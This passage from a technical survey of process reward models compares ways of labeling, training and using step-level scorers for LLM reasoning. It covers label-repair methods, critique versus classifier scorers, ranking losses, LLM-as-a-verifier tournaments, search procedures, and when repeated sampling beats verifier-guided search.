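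The filter is much better at removing wrong labels from sound steps than from flawed ones. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects the sound step from the earlier example 5% of the time and overlooks the flawed one 40% of the time, independently of the rollouts. Out of 100 such sound steps, the filter keeps about 56 and mislabels only two of them. Out of 100 such flawed steps, it keeps about 43, of which 33 are labeled correct. The filter removes many bad labels from these flawed steps, but most of the remaining labels are still wrong, because when the judge overlooks a flaw and the completer repairs it, both sources label the step correct. The filter also discards hard cases on which the two sources disagree, even when one of them is right.

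The training labels greatly affect how well a scorer finds mistakes in solutions that still reach the right answer. On such solutions in ProcessBench, the same base model located an average of 3.8% of the mistakes after training on Math-Shepherd's labels, 38.2% after training on PRM800K, and 53.9% after training on the filtered labels.

### Repairing rollout labels

Judges as strong as Qwen2.5-72B take more compute to run, and a scorer trained on their labels partly copies their abilities. Ding and colleagues tried to clean up rollout labels without a stronger model. Their method, SCAN, uses the completer's *self-confidence*, the share of its attempts that solve the problem when it starts from the beginning. They found that the completer placed the first mistake too early mostly on problems where its self-confidence was low. A strong completer tended to place it too late on problems where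 its self-confidence was high, because it could repair the first mistake and failed only after more had accumulated.

SCAN therefore labels steps only for problems that the completer usually solves. It accepts right-answer solutions to those problems as entirely correct and spends rollouts only on solutions with a wrong answer. For the last two steps before the first one from which all rollouts fail, it replaces the hard label with

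label = min((M/K) / self-confidence, 1)

If two of eight rollouts from a step succeed, and the completer solves the problem 75% of the time, the step is labeled 0.33 (0.25 divided by 0.75) instead of 1. Dividing by the completer's success rate on the problem, called its self-confidence, makes labels from strong and weak completers more comparable. The lower label also allows for the mistake being a step or two earlier than the rollouts indicate.

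On ProcessBench data, SCAN reduced the share of noisy labels from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ding and colleagues produced 197,000 training examples in 374.5 GPU hours, and a scorer trained on them reached an F1 of 59.1, compared with 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K. SCAN also helped when they added a judge. With 100,000 examples and labels from the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ, F1 was 60.8 with SCAN and 52.5 without it.

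SCAN avoids labeling many sound steps as wrong, mainly by leaving out hard problems. The resulting scorer is still weak on hard problems, accepting only 47.8% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, against 87.3% for the one trained on PRM800K. The method softens labels for flawed steps shortly before a detected failure, but Ding and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot find mistakes inside solutions that reach the right answer, because it accepts those solutions without checking their steps. In a small check of 60 errors, their scorer caught 15 of 20 calculation mistakes but only 9 of 20 logical ones and 10 of 20 conceptual ones.

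Xie and colleagues address repaired mistakes by having a small judge check, for each successful rollout, whether a later step explicitly corrected the step being labeled. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. If the judge catches 90% of repairs, the flawed step in the earlier example has only a 2% chance per rollout of appearing correct, and the chance that it is labeled correct falls from 83% to 1 − 0.98^8 = 15%. But this method can only turn successes into failures, so it cannot fix the label of a sound step from which all rollouts fail.

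For those, Xie and colleagues train a scorer on the corrected labels. When its prediction differs from a step's label by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the prediction. For example, a step labeled 0 that the scorer rates at 0.8 would be relabeled 0.8. They repeat this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1. Average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with raw rollout labels, 44.3 after removing repaired successes, and 57.4 after the relabeling.

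The relabeling is based on the assumption that when the scorer's prediction strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong, but the evidence for this is thin. After the first correction, around three in ten labels still differed from human ones on PRM800K data. Retraining can smooth out errors that have no pattern the scorer can learn, but if rollouts consistently mislabel a certain kind of step, the scorer can learn to make the same errors, and those labels then go uncorrected. The OlympiadBench results suggest that sound steps benefited little. Over the two repairs, the share of first mistakes located rose from 12.6% to 35.8%, while the share of sound solutions accepted stayed at about 60%.

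### Labels for reasoning that corrects itself

Newer models often write long solutions in which they make a mistake, identify it and try something else. Labels that stop at the first mistake don't cover the steps that correct it. Yang and colleagues tested existing scorers on two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one with no mistakes and one with mistakes that were later corrected. Math-Shepherd's scorer classified 79% of the first set as correct but only 27% of the second. For the scorer that Zhang and colleagues had trained on filtered labels, the share fell from 98% to 88%.

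Yang and colleagues label every step with a judge that follows two rules. Under the first, *error propagation*, the judge marks a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. Under the second, *error cessation*, it marks a step right if it corrects the mistake or begins a new, sound approach. In the counting problem, "50 + 33 = 83 integers qualify" is wrong, and so is "so 17 integers do not qualify", which builds on it. If the solution continues with "the multiples of 6 were counted twice, so subtract 16", that step is right. The rules depend on sensible boundaries between steps, so they first trained a generator to divide its reasoning by meaning instead of by line breaks.

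For comparison, they also labeled about a million steps with eight rollouts each, which took about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors, or roughly 83 seconds per step. They report that the judge was much faster but don't give its processor time. The judge's labels also produced a better scorer than rollout labels for the same solutions. When choosing among 64 solutions per problem on the 500-problem MATH test, the scorer trained on the judge's labels was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on rollout labels.

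The rules credit a recovery but still count the earlier mistake as wrong, which removes a mismatch that the other repairs leave in place. Labels can still be wrong if the judge misreads a step. Part of the measured advantage in finding wrong steps may also come from sharing a judge between training and testing, since o1 helped label the test set and supplied the labels in the published example of the training data.

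Labels after the first mistake seem to help mainly by adding more training data rather than a new kind of information. A scorer trained on the same solutions without those labels chose correctly on 78.0% of the MATH problems, compared with 79.2% for one trained on all the labels. The difference disappeared when Yang and colleagues added solutions until both scorers had the same number of labels. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, the scorer with labels for every step still led by 23.3% to 16.7%, but that is a difference of two problems out of 30.

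## Choosing and training the scorer

Nearly every scorer starts as a pretrained language model. Developers can train it to output a number for each step, train it to write a critique before its verdict, or prompt it to judge without further training. The choice determines how many labels they need and how much compute each score takes.

### Classifiers and critique writers

A classifier reads the problem and the steps so far and outputs one number per step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) describe a common design in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They insert a marker after every step, run the text through a language model, and take the model's internal state at each marker. A small network converts that state into the probability that the step is correct. Because the model reads from left to right, the state at a marker depends only on the text before it, so one pass scores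 every step of a finished solution. In the step-by-step loop, the classifier can reuse its computation for the shared text and read only the new candidates.

A critique writer explains what is right or wrong with a step and then gives a verdict. This uses reasoning skills that the language model already has, so it can need far fewer labels. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) introduces ThinkPRM, a critique writer trained with as few as 8,000 step labels, 1% of the number in PRM800K. It reportedly outperforms classifiers trained on orders of magnitude more labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) removes the need for known answers as well. A model assesses a solution, criticises that assessment and merges the two into a refined assessment, which is used to train a critique writer.

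Critiques don't always lead to better choices. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared how well several scorers chose among the same solutions to 500 MATH problems. With eight candidates per problem, two published scorers that write critiques, R-PRM and GenPRM, picked a correct solution for 49.8% and 50.8% of problems, while a classifier built on a 3-billion-parameter model and trained on Math-Shepherd's labels did so for 54.2%. With 16 candidates, R-PRM reached 51.2%, and GenPRM and the classifier both reached 55.2%. The scorers had different training data, so the test does not isolate the effect of writing a critique. It also did not include ThinkPRM.

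Critiques also require much more computation. If a task takes 20 steps, with eight candidates per step and 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) per candidate, the generator writes 8,000 tokens. A 300-token critique of each candidate adds 48,000, whereas a classifier only has to read the candidates. In return, developers get an explanation they can inspect, and they can sample several critiques and average the verdicts.

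### Training on labels or on comparisons

The usual training objective for a classifier is *cross-entropy*. The loss for each label is −ln p, where p is the probability that the scorer gave to the true label. If r_t is the predicted probability that step t is correct, and the first mistake is at step j, the loss for the solution is

loss = −ln(1 − r_j) − (ln r_1 + … + ln r_(j−1)).

For a solution whose third step is the first mistake, a scorer that outputs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 has a loss of −ln(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), or 0.69. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss across the dataset.

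A *ranking loss* instead compares candidates from the same partial solution s. If a is better than b, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(R(s, a) − R(s, b)),

where R is the scorer's number and σ is the function from the definition of preference above. With more than two candidates, the loss can be −ln of the best candidate's share, e^R(s, a) divided by the sum of e^R over all the candidates.

The ranking loss matches step selection more closely than cross-entropy does because the selector uses only the order of the candidates. If scorer X gives the sound candidate A from the counting problem a 0.20 chance of being correct and the flawed candidate C a 0.10 chance, while scorer Y gives them 0.49 and 0.51, then X would select A and Y would select C. Yet cross-entropy is lower for Y (1.43) than for X (1.71), because X gives A such a low probability of being correct. With R as the log-odds of each probability,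 the ranking loss is 0.37 for X and 0.73 for Y, so it favours the scorer that makes the right choice. Cross-entropy also rewards a scorer for recognising that a problem is hard and lowering all its scores, which doesn't help choose among candidates for that problem.

A ranking loss can be used only when the same partial solution has at least two candidate next steps of different quality. Preference scores also cannot show when every candidate is bad, so a system that must detect this needs cross-entropy or a combination of both losses.

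Some methods described as ranking don't compare rival candidates. PQM (Li and Li, 2025) trains a scorer to put the steps within a single solution in the right order. Zhang, Shan and colleagues point out that its scores may therefore not be comparable between solutions. PQM still did better than a classifier in 20 of their 24 beam-search comparisons, though by only 0.8 percentage points on average. This is mild evidence for learning an order, but it doesn't measure the benefit of training on rival candidates.

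### Prompting a model to judge

Developers without step labels can prompt a general language model to judge the candidates. *Pointwise* scoring rates each candidate separately, *pairwise* scoring compares two at a time, and *listwise* scoring shows all the candidates in one prompt and asks for the best. For nine candidates, pointwise scoring takes nine calls, pairwise scoring takes 36 if it compares every pair, and listwise scoring takes one.

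Pointwise ratings take little compute but often give several candidates the same score. Pairwise comparison makes small differences easier to judge, but the model may be biased towards whichever candidate comes first. Listwise scoring needs the fewest calls, but the prompt gets longer with every candidate and the order can still matter.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of pointwise and pairwise scoring on whole solutions. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, choosing with a pointwise judge raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.5%, and an existing pairwise method raised it to 73.3%. On SWE-Bench Lite, a set of software bugs to fix, the pointwise judge raised the score from 23.5% to 29.7%, and the pairwise method raised it to 31.0%. The pairwise method had three times the judging budget, so part of its lead may come from the extra calls.

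A tournament can avoid most of the pairwise comparisons. Kwok and colleagues arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours, so each appears once in first position and once in second. They then compare every candidate with the k leaders from this round. With 20 attempts per task on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, a random attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Comparing all pairs to choose an attempt raised the success rate to 67.4% with 13,111 comparisons, while the tournament with three leaders reached 66.2% with 4,723.

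Gadetsky and colleagues found evidence that models can judge several solutions better together than separately. They placed solutions one after another in a prompt, marked each step as correct or incorrect, and measured the joint probability a language model assigned to the marks. They then trained a classifier to propose marks that score highly on this measure, without using step labels or known answers. The classifier was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at locating first mistakes than the same language model judging each solution separately. However, the joint score could be misleadingly high when the first mistake was marked at the same position in every solution, and the researchers had to correct for this. They also used joint scoring only in training, so the result does not show how well a model picks the best step from a list.

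### LLM-as-a-Verifier

The scorer that Kwok and colleagues propose reduces ties without any training. An ordinary judge outputs one score, usually the one it finds most probable. Their method uses the probability that the model gives to every score on the scale:

R = average over criteria and repeats of Σ p(score) × score.

Suppose the model, scoring on a five-point scale, gives candidate X a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and candidate Y a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. An ordinary judge gives both a 5. The expected scores are 4.6 for X and 4.9 for Y, so Y ranks higher.

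The full method shows two candidates in one prompt and scores both on a 20-level scale. For coding agents, it gives separate scores for meeting the requirements, producing the right output and showing no signs of errors. It rescales each candidate's average score to between 0 and 1, then applies the logistic function σ to the difference. The result, between 0.27 and 0.73, works as a weight in the tournament but not as an estimate of the probability that one candidate is better.

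In one example, two agents rewrote a slow database query, but only one properly checked that its version returned the same results. Over 100 evaluations, an ordinary five-point judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied the other 88. Using expected scores on the same scale, the method preferred the correct attempt 69 times and the wrong one 31 times. With 20 levels instead of five, it preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Breaking the judge's ties at random would give about 56 correct choices, so expected scores add useful information, but they also turn many ties into wrong choices.

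Across pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, using the probabilities of 20 score tokens instead of one raised the method's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging reduces random variation but does not remove any consistent bias.

Kwok and colleagues also used the method to select single actions. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed as it proposed more candidates per step. TauBench consists of simulated customer-service tasks.

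| Candidates per step | TauBench (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Terminal-Bench (Gemini 3 Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.7% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 51.4% |
| 9 | 55.7% | 54.3% |

Three candidates gave about three quarters of the gain from nine on TauBench, but only about a third on Terminal-Bench. The gain from nine on Terminal-Bench was 4.5 percentage points, or about four tasks if the experiment used the 89 tasks of V2. The best-known results from the same work come from choosing among whole attempts. Selecting one of five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised success on Terminal-Bench V2 from 83.1% to 86.5%.

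The method needs the probabilities of the score tokens, which some commercial models do not provide. Kwok and colleagues worked around this by having GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both attempts and passing it to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. With one evaluation per pair, this approach was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

### Learning from final answers

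To train a step scorer from final answers alone, a method must make an assumption about how steps determine the result.

#### The implicit reward

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, assume that a solution's score is the sum of its step scores. They start with two copies of a language model and train one while keeping the other fixed as a reference. A solution's score is

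r = β · ln(P_trained / P_reference),

where each P is the probability that a model gives to the solution's text, and β is a scaling constant. Training pushes this score up for solutions with right answers and down for the rest. The logarithm of a text's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its parts, so the same formula applied to one step gives that step's score. With their setting of β = 0.05, a step that the trained model finds twice as probable as the reference does scores 0.05 × ln 2, or 0.035.

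Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these scores equals a weighted average of the final score over the reference model's possible continuations, with more weight on high-scoring ones. The total can therefore act like a value. But this equation holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, because each model's probabilities add up to one. The scores are useful only if training has taught the model to separate right solutions from wrong ones.

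The final answer constrains only the total of the step scores, so a later mistake also lowers the scores of correct early steps. Training on many solutions can correct this if the same early steps also appear in successful ones. The method doesn't need rollout labels, which Yuan and colleagues estimate take 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model (ORM). In their tests, it was also better than their version of Math-Shepherd at choosing among finished solutions.

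Later comparisons are less encouraging, especially for choosing steps. In beam search with 100 samples on MATH, Zhang, Shan and colleagues measured 47.5% accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter implicit scorer, compared with 58.1% for an ORM and 58.0% for a step classifier. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that the implicit method also did slightly worse than a majority vote when choosing finished solutions, averaging 49.6% against 50.2%. Both groups retrained the method on different data from that used in the original work. The method also requires running two models for each score, although Yuan and colleagues could drop the reference model with little or no loss when they started from a model already trained on preferences.

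#### Conditional reward modelling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues assume that a solution fails when it enters a *wrong state*, from which it can no longer reach the right answer. Their scorer estimates h_t, the probability that step t enters such a state given that no earlier step did. The probability that a solution succeeds is the product

S = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_T).

If three steps have h values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.60, S is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40, or 37%. Candidates from the same partial solution share all the earlier factors, so only the last factor affects their ranking. The full product is useful when beam search compares different partial solutions. In the beam-search test above, this scorer reached 63.0%.

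Besides final answers, it learns from the position of the first wrong state in each failed solution, taken from Math-Shepherd's labels. Without those positions, a low product shows that some step failed but not which one. With 128 finished solutions to choose from, accuracy was 56.6% when training used all the positions, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 38.2% with none, compared with 44.8% for a majority vote. Without positions, accuracy also fell as the number of candidates grew, from 47.0% with eight to 38.2% with 128.

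#### The weakest link

Jia, Fang and colleagues assume that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong. They train a classifier to estimate p_t, the probability that the solution contains a mistake by step t, by comparing a combination of these estimates with the final result.

The researchers combine the step estimates p_t in a weighted average, with weights proportional to e^(p_t/α). When they used the largest p_t instead, the scorer learned to give meaningful estimates only after the last step, when its input included the entire solution. For estimates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, the weighted average is 0.87 with α = 0.2 and 0.51 with α = 1. A larger α spreads training more evenly across the steps instead of concentrating it on the most suspicious one.

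A 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's solutions, without the step labels, reached an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. PQM reached 38.1, the implicit reward 32.5, and training on Math-Shepherd's own labels 27.8. But the researchers chose α using the step labels in ProcessBench's MATH part. On the other three parts, the lead over PQM was about 1.0 points, down from 2.1 overall, and PQM did better on the two hardest. The method also did best at choosing among finished solutions, averaging 55.2% against 54.2% for SCAN, the next best.

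In another experiment, Jia, Fang and colleagues labeled a solution as wrong if human annotators had marked any of its steps as wrong. A scorer trained on these solution labels nearly matched one trained directly on the step labels. This labeling rule guaranteed that the weakest-link assumption held. With ordinary final-answer labels, the assumption is only approximately true, and the researchers acknowledge that their method still lags behind training on human step labels.

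### When a right answer hides a wrong step

Suppose a solution to the counting problem includes the false claim that "exactly 83 integers qualify", then subtracts 16 and answers 67. The solution counts as a success under all three methods. The implicit reward therefore makes the text of the claim more probable, conditional reward modelling lowers the claim's h, and the weakest-link method lowers the claim's estimated chance of being a mistake.

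A solution can contain a false claim and still reach the right answer. This is consistent with the definition used in conditional reward modelling, which doesn't count a mistake as a wrong state if the solution can repair it, so the resulting score is closer to a value score than a correctness score. It contradicts the central assumption of the weakest-link method. The damage depends on how often false claims lead to right answers. If a false claim does so only 15% of the time, failures outnumber successes and a scorer can still learn to distrust it. On a yes-or-no question, faulty reasoning can reach the right answer half the time or more, so final answers give a much weaker signal against it.

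### Matching the scorer to the task

These results come from different models, datasets and budgets, so the table is a rough guide. The first four scorers rely on new tasks resembling the training data.

| Labels available | Scorer | Cost per candidate | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many step labels | Classifier, with a ranking loss if the labels compare rival candidates | Low: reads the step once | Scoring many candidates |
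| A few thousand step labels | Critique writer such as ThinkPRM | High: writes a critique | Hard reasoning with few candidates |
| Final answers and some first-mistake positions | Conditional reward model | Low: reads the step once | Beam search |
| Final answers only | Weakest-link classifier | Low: reads the step once | Tasks where wrong steps seldom reach right answers |
| None | Prompted model with expected scores | High: several calls to a general model | Agents and new kinds of task |

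## Using the scores to choose among candidates

A system can use scores to keep the highest-scoring candidate at every step, to develop several partial solutions in parallel, or to rank finished solutions at the end. Keeping more candidates for longer protects against the scorer's mistakes but takes more computation.

### The search procedures

The compute estimates below assume that a solution takes T steps and that the scorer is a classifier, so scoring a finished solution takes one call.

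*Ranking whole solutions* discards nothing until the end, when the system returns the highest-scoring of N independent solutions.

*Greedy choice* is the basic selection loop with K candidates per step. If K is eight, it generates about as much text as generating eight whole solutions and ranking them.

*Beam search* keeps b partial solutions instead of one:

1. Generate K first steps and score them.
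2. Keep the b partial solutions with the highest scores and permanently discard the rest.
3. Generate K/b next steps for each of them, which gives K new candidates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all b solutions are finished, then choose among them.

In beam search, all the surviving candidates can descend from the same earlier step and share any mistake it contains. *Diverse verifier tree search*, one of the methods compared in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), prevents this by running several smaller, independent beam searches.

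*Best-first search* stores every partial solution that it has not yet extended. In each round, it generates K candidate next steps for the partial solution with the highest score, and it stops when it reaches a finished solution. If a promising path gets worse, the search can return to an alternative from many steps earlier.

*Monte Carlo tree search* also keeps everything, and it judges a partial solution by how well its continuations turn out:

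1. Select: starting from the problem, move repeatedly to the next step with the best balance of a high average score and few visits, until reaching a partial solution that has not been extended.
2. Expand: generate K next steps from it.
3. Roll out: continue from a new step to a final answer and score the finished solution.
4. Update: include this score in the average of every partial solution along the path.

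A common rule for the first stage adds c·√(ln n / n_i) to a step's average score, where n is the number of visits to the partial solution before it, n_i is the number of visits to the step itself, and c is a constant. Suppose that after 20 visits, one step has an average of 0.70 over 15 visits and another has 0.60 over 5 visits. With c = 0.5, the totals are 0.92 and 0.99, so the search tries the second step next.

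*Threshold pruning* keeps every candidate that scores above a fixed number, such as 0.5. It may keep all the candidates for an easy step and none for a hard one. If it keeps none, the system has to generate more candidates or return to an earlier step. A given score must mean the same thing at every step, so preference scores are unsuitable.

| Procedure | Keeps | Discards for good | Steps generated | Scorer calls |
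|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking N whole solutions | All N solutions | Nothing until the end | N × T | N |
| Greedy choice | One path | K − 1 candidates per step | K × T | K × T |
| Beam search | b paths | K − b candidates per step | K × T | K × T |
| Best-first search | Every path | Nothing | At least K × T, with no fixed limit | One per generated step |
| Monte Carlo tree search, R rounds | Every path | Nothing | Up to about R × (K + T) | R, if it scores only finished solutions |
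| Threshold pruning | Candidates above the threshold | Candidates below it | Varies | One per generated step |

Best-first search and Monte Carlo tree search return to earlier partial solutions, which an agent often can't do once it has acted.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared most of these procedures on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the scorer was the 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on filtered labels.

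| Procedure | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4% | 82 |
| Ranking 8 whole solutions by last-step score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Greedy choice, 6 candidates | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy choice, 20 candidates | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, 4 paths | 71.8% | 202 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |

No search procedure did better on average than ranking whole solutions, and most used far more tokens. The exception was greedy choice with six candidates, which used about a third fewer tokens but scored about one point lower. Best-first search reached a final answer on only 53% of problems. This is probably because longer partial solutions contain more steps that can lower their score, so the search keeps returning to short ones.

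One test set, MMLU STEM, lowers the average for Monte Carlo tree search, which scored 31.7% there, compared with 74.0% for ranking whole solutions. On the other 22 sets, tree search averaged 73.0% and ranking averaged 72.6%, though tree search generated 11 times as many tokens overall.

Cinquin and colleagues attribute these results to unreliable scores early in a solution. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Part of this gap would remain even if the scorer judged each step's correctness perfectly, because a sound early step doesn't prevent later mistakes. Whatever the cause, early scores are a weaker basis than late ones for discarding a path.

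### Combining step scores into a path score

To rank finished solutions, or partial solutions that differ in several steps, a system has to combine step scores into one number. The right way to combine them depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, their product is the probability that every step is correct. Taking the minimum instead ranks each solution by its lowest-scoring step.

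If the scores measure value, the last score already reflects the earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should then use the last score alone, because multiplying the scores counts the same risks several times. The mean has no comparable interpretation, whether or not the scores measure value, and high scores on several good steps can offset a low score on a bad one.

Suppose two solutions have these step scores:

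| Path | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40, 0.70, 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Y | 0.85, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Ranking by the product of the step scores puts Y first, and ranking by the last step's score puts X first. If these are correctness scores, Y is the better choice, because X probably contains a mistake in its first step. If they are value scores, X is better, because its later steps raised the chance of success to 95%, even though it started from a position where the generator usually fails.

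The product also favours short solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60, while three steps that each score 0.85 have a product of 0.61. This is reasonable if the scores are accurate probabilities, since a longer solution has more chances to go wrong. But if a scorer never gives an obvious step more than 0.95, the product penalises long solutions unfairly. The geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product for a solution with T steps, removes this penalty for length. *Grounding the Score* (2026), a study of scorers for problems with images, found that the geometric mean was the best or nearly the best rule for choosing among eight solutions.

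Scoring a path by its lowest step score can cause ties when a system chooses one step at a time. If an earlier step scored 0.40, candidates scoring 0.50 and 0.90 both produce a path minimum of 0.40. When candidates extend the same partial solution, it is better to compare only the scores of the new steps.

Experiments only partly support choosing the rule for combining step scores according to what the scores mean. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that the last-step rule did poorly for scorers trained on human labels and much better for scorers trained on rollout labels. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern among scorers they had trained themselves, but the last step was never the best rule for three scorers that other groups had trained on rollout labels. Results also conflict for the scorer trained on filtered labels. With the same 7-billion-parameter generator, Zhang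 and colleagues measured 67.6% for the product and 66.1% for the last step. Cinquin and colleagues measured 72.0% and 72.7% on a larger collection of test sets, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The evidence against two other rules, taking the sum or the maximum of the step scores, is clearer. In the same experiment by Cinquin and colleagues, the sum gave 67.6% and the maximum gave 68.8%. A sum rewards extra steps, and a maximum ignores every step except the highest-scoring one. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) also found that the maximum did poorly, while the mean did slightly better than the minimum.

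With finished solutions, an agent can also add up the scores of all the solutions that give the same answer and choose the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions to the counting problem give 67 and score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, while one gives 83 and scores 0.9. Picking the top-scoring solution gives 83, but the weighted vote gives 67, with a total of 1.6 to 0.9. Ding and colleagues found that this kind of vote did better than picking the solution with the highest minimum score. The vote requires solutions with matching answers, and matches are harder to find among single steps.

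### How much a noisy scorer can gain

A simple model shows how the gain from best-of-N depends on the scorer's accuracy. Assume that the scores and true qualities of the candidates are jointly normal with correlation r, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. Then

quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise,

where the noise averages zero and is independent of the score. Picking the highest score therefore doesn't favour candidates with good or bad noise, so the winner's noise also averages zero. If m_N is the expected highest score among N independent candidates,

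expected quality of the winner = r × m_N.

| Candidates (N) | m_N | Gain with r = 0.5 | Gain with r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.59 |

Adding candidates has quickly diminishing returns. Going from one candidate to four raises m_N by 1.03, while going from eight to 16 raises it by only about 0.35. A better scorer can help more than extra candidates, since four candidates with r = 0.9 give a larger gain than 16 with r = 0.5.

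The gain also depends on how much the candidates differ. If their values have a standard deviation of 0.10, a scorer with r = 0.5 raises the chance of success by about 7 percentage points with eight candidates and 9 with 16. If the candidates are nearly equivalent, even a perfect scorer helps little. The relevant correlation is among candidates from the same partial solution, because a scorer can raise its correlation across a whole dataset just by recognising easy problems.

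The winner's score overstates its quality because taking the maximum favours candidates whose scores are too high as well as candidates that are good. With 16 candidates and r = 0.5, the winner's score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, but its quality is only 0.88 above. The gap, (1 − r) × m_N, grows with N. Under this model, multiplying the winning score by r gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality.

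In the model, more candidates always help as long as r is positive. But with real scorers, adding candidates can lower accuracy. In one test in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, an ordinary classifier chose a correct solution for 21.2% of MATH problems when it had eight candidates and 17.2% when it had 128. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 43.6% to 29.5%. The correlation cannot have stayed constant, because the additional high scores went mostly to bad solutions. This is called over-optimisation, in which pushing a score higher eventually lowers true quality.

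### The cost of pruning

Beam search and greedy choice cannot recover once they discard every path that could still succeed. Suppose the chance of keeping at least one such path is 97% per step, independently of the other steps. After 20 steps, the chance that one remains is 0.97^20, or 54%. At 99% per step it is 82%, and the search would need about 99.5% per step to reach 90%.

Repeated sampling, which generates whole solutions without discarding any partway through, has no such limit. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56% with 16 independent attempts and 81% with 32. A search that keeps a valid path 54% of the time is therefore far better than a single attempt but worse than 16 attempts.

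This comparison holds the search's retention rate fixed. A wider beam should raise that rate, since the scorer only has to rank one valid path among the top b. The size of the increase depends on where the scorer ranks the valid paths.

### When repeated sampling overtakes search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found this crossover in practice. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators on GSM8K and MATH, and guided beam search with either a value scorer trained on final answers or a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. They compared b independent attempts with a search that finished b solutions and generated 8b candidates at each step.

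With one finished solution, the PRM-guided search on GSM8K had coverage more than 20 points higher than repeated sampling. It had fallen behind by 16 solutions and trailed by about five points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the search guided by the value scorer at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The table shows how many percentage points higher coverage was with the search than with repeated sampling on MATH, using DeepSeekMath. For the last row, the researchers trained the generator and scorers without any Level 5 problems.

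| Problems | Value scorer, 1 solution | Value scorer, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

These comparisons match the number of finished solutions, which favours the search because it generated about eight times as many steps as repeated sampling. The search led when there were few solutions, but at 32 it found fewer correct answers than repeated sampling.

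Coverage favours repeated sampling. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts is correct, even if the system cannot tell which one. This is the right measure when a program can check the results, as in formal proof search. When the system must return one answer without such a check, a scorer has to pick out a correct attempt, and repeated sampling could lose much of its lead.

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues ran 4 or 16 rollouts from each candidate and counted the candidate as valid if any rollout reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the value scorer, the scorer discarded every valid candidate at some step. In the rest, the generator produced no valid candidate at some step. They also tested the first selection with up to 256 candidates. As the number grew, more problems had a valid candidate, but the scorer barely got better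 at keeping one and sometimes got worse. Since one lucky rollout was enough to make a candidate valid, some of the discarded candidates probably had little chance of leading to the right answer.

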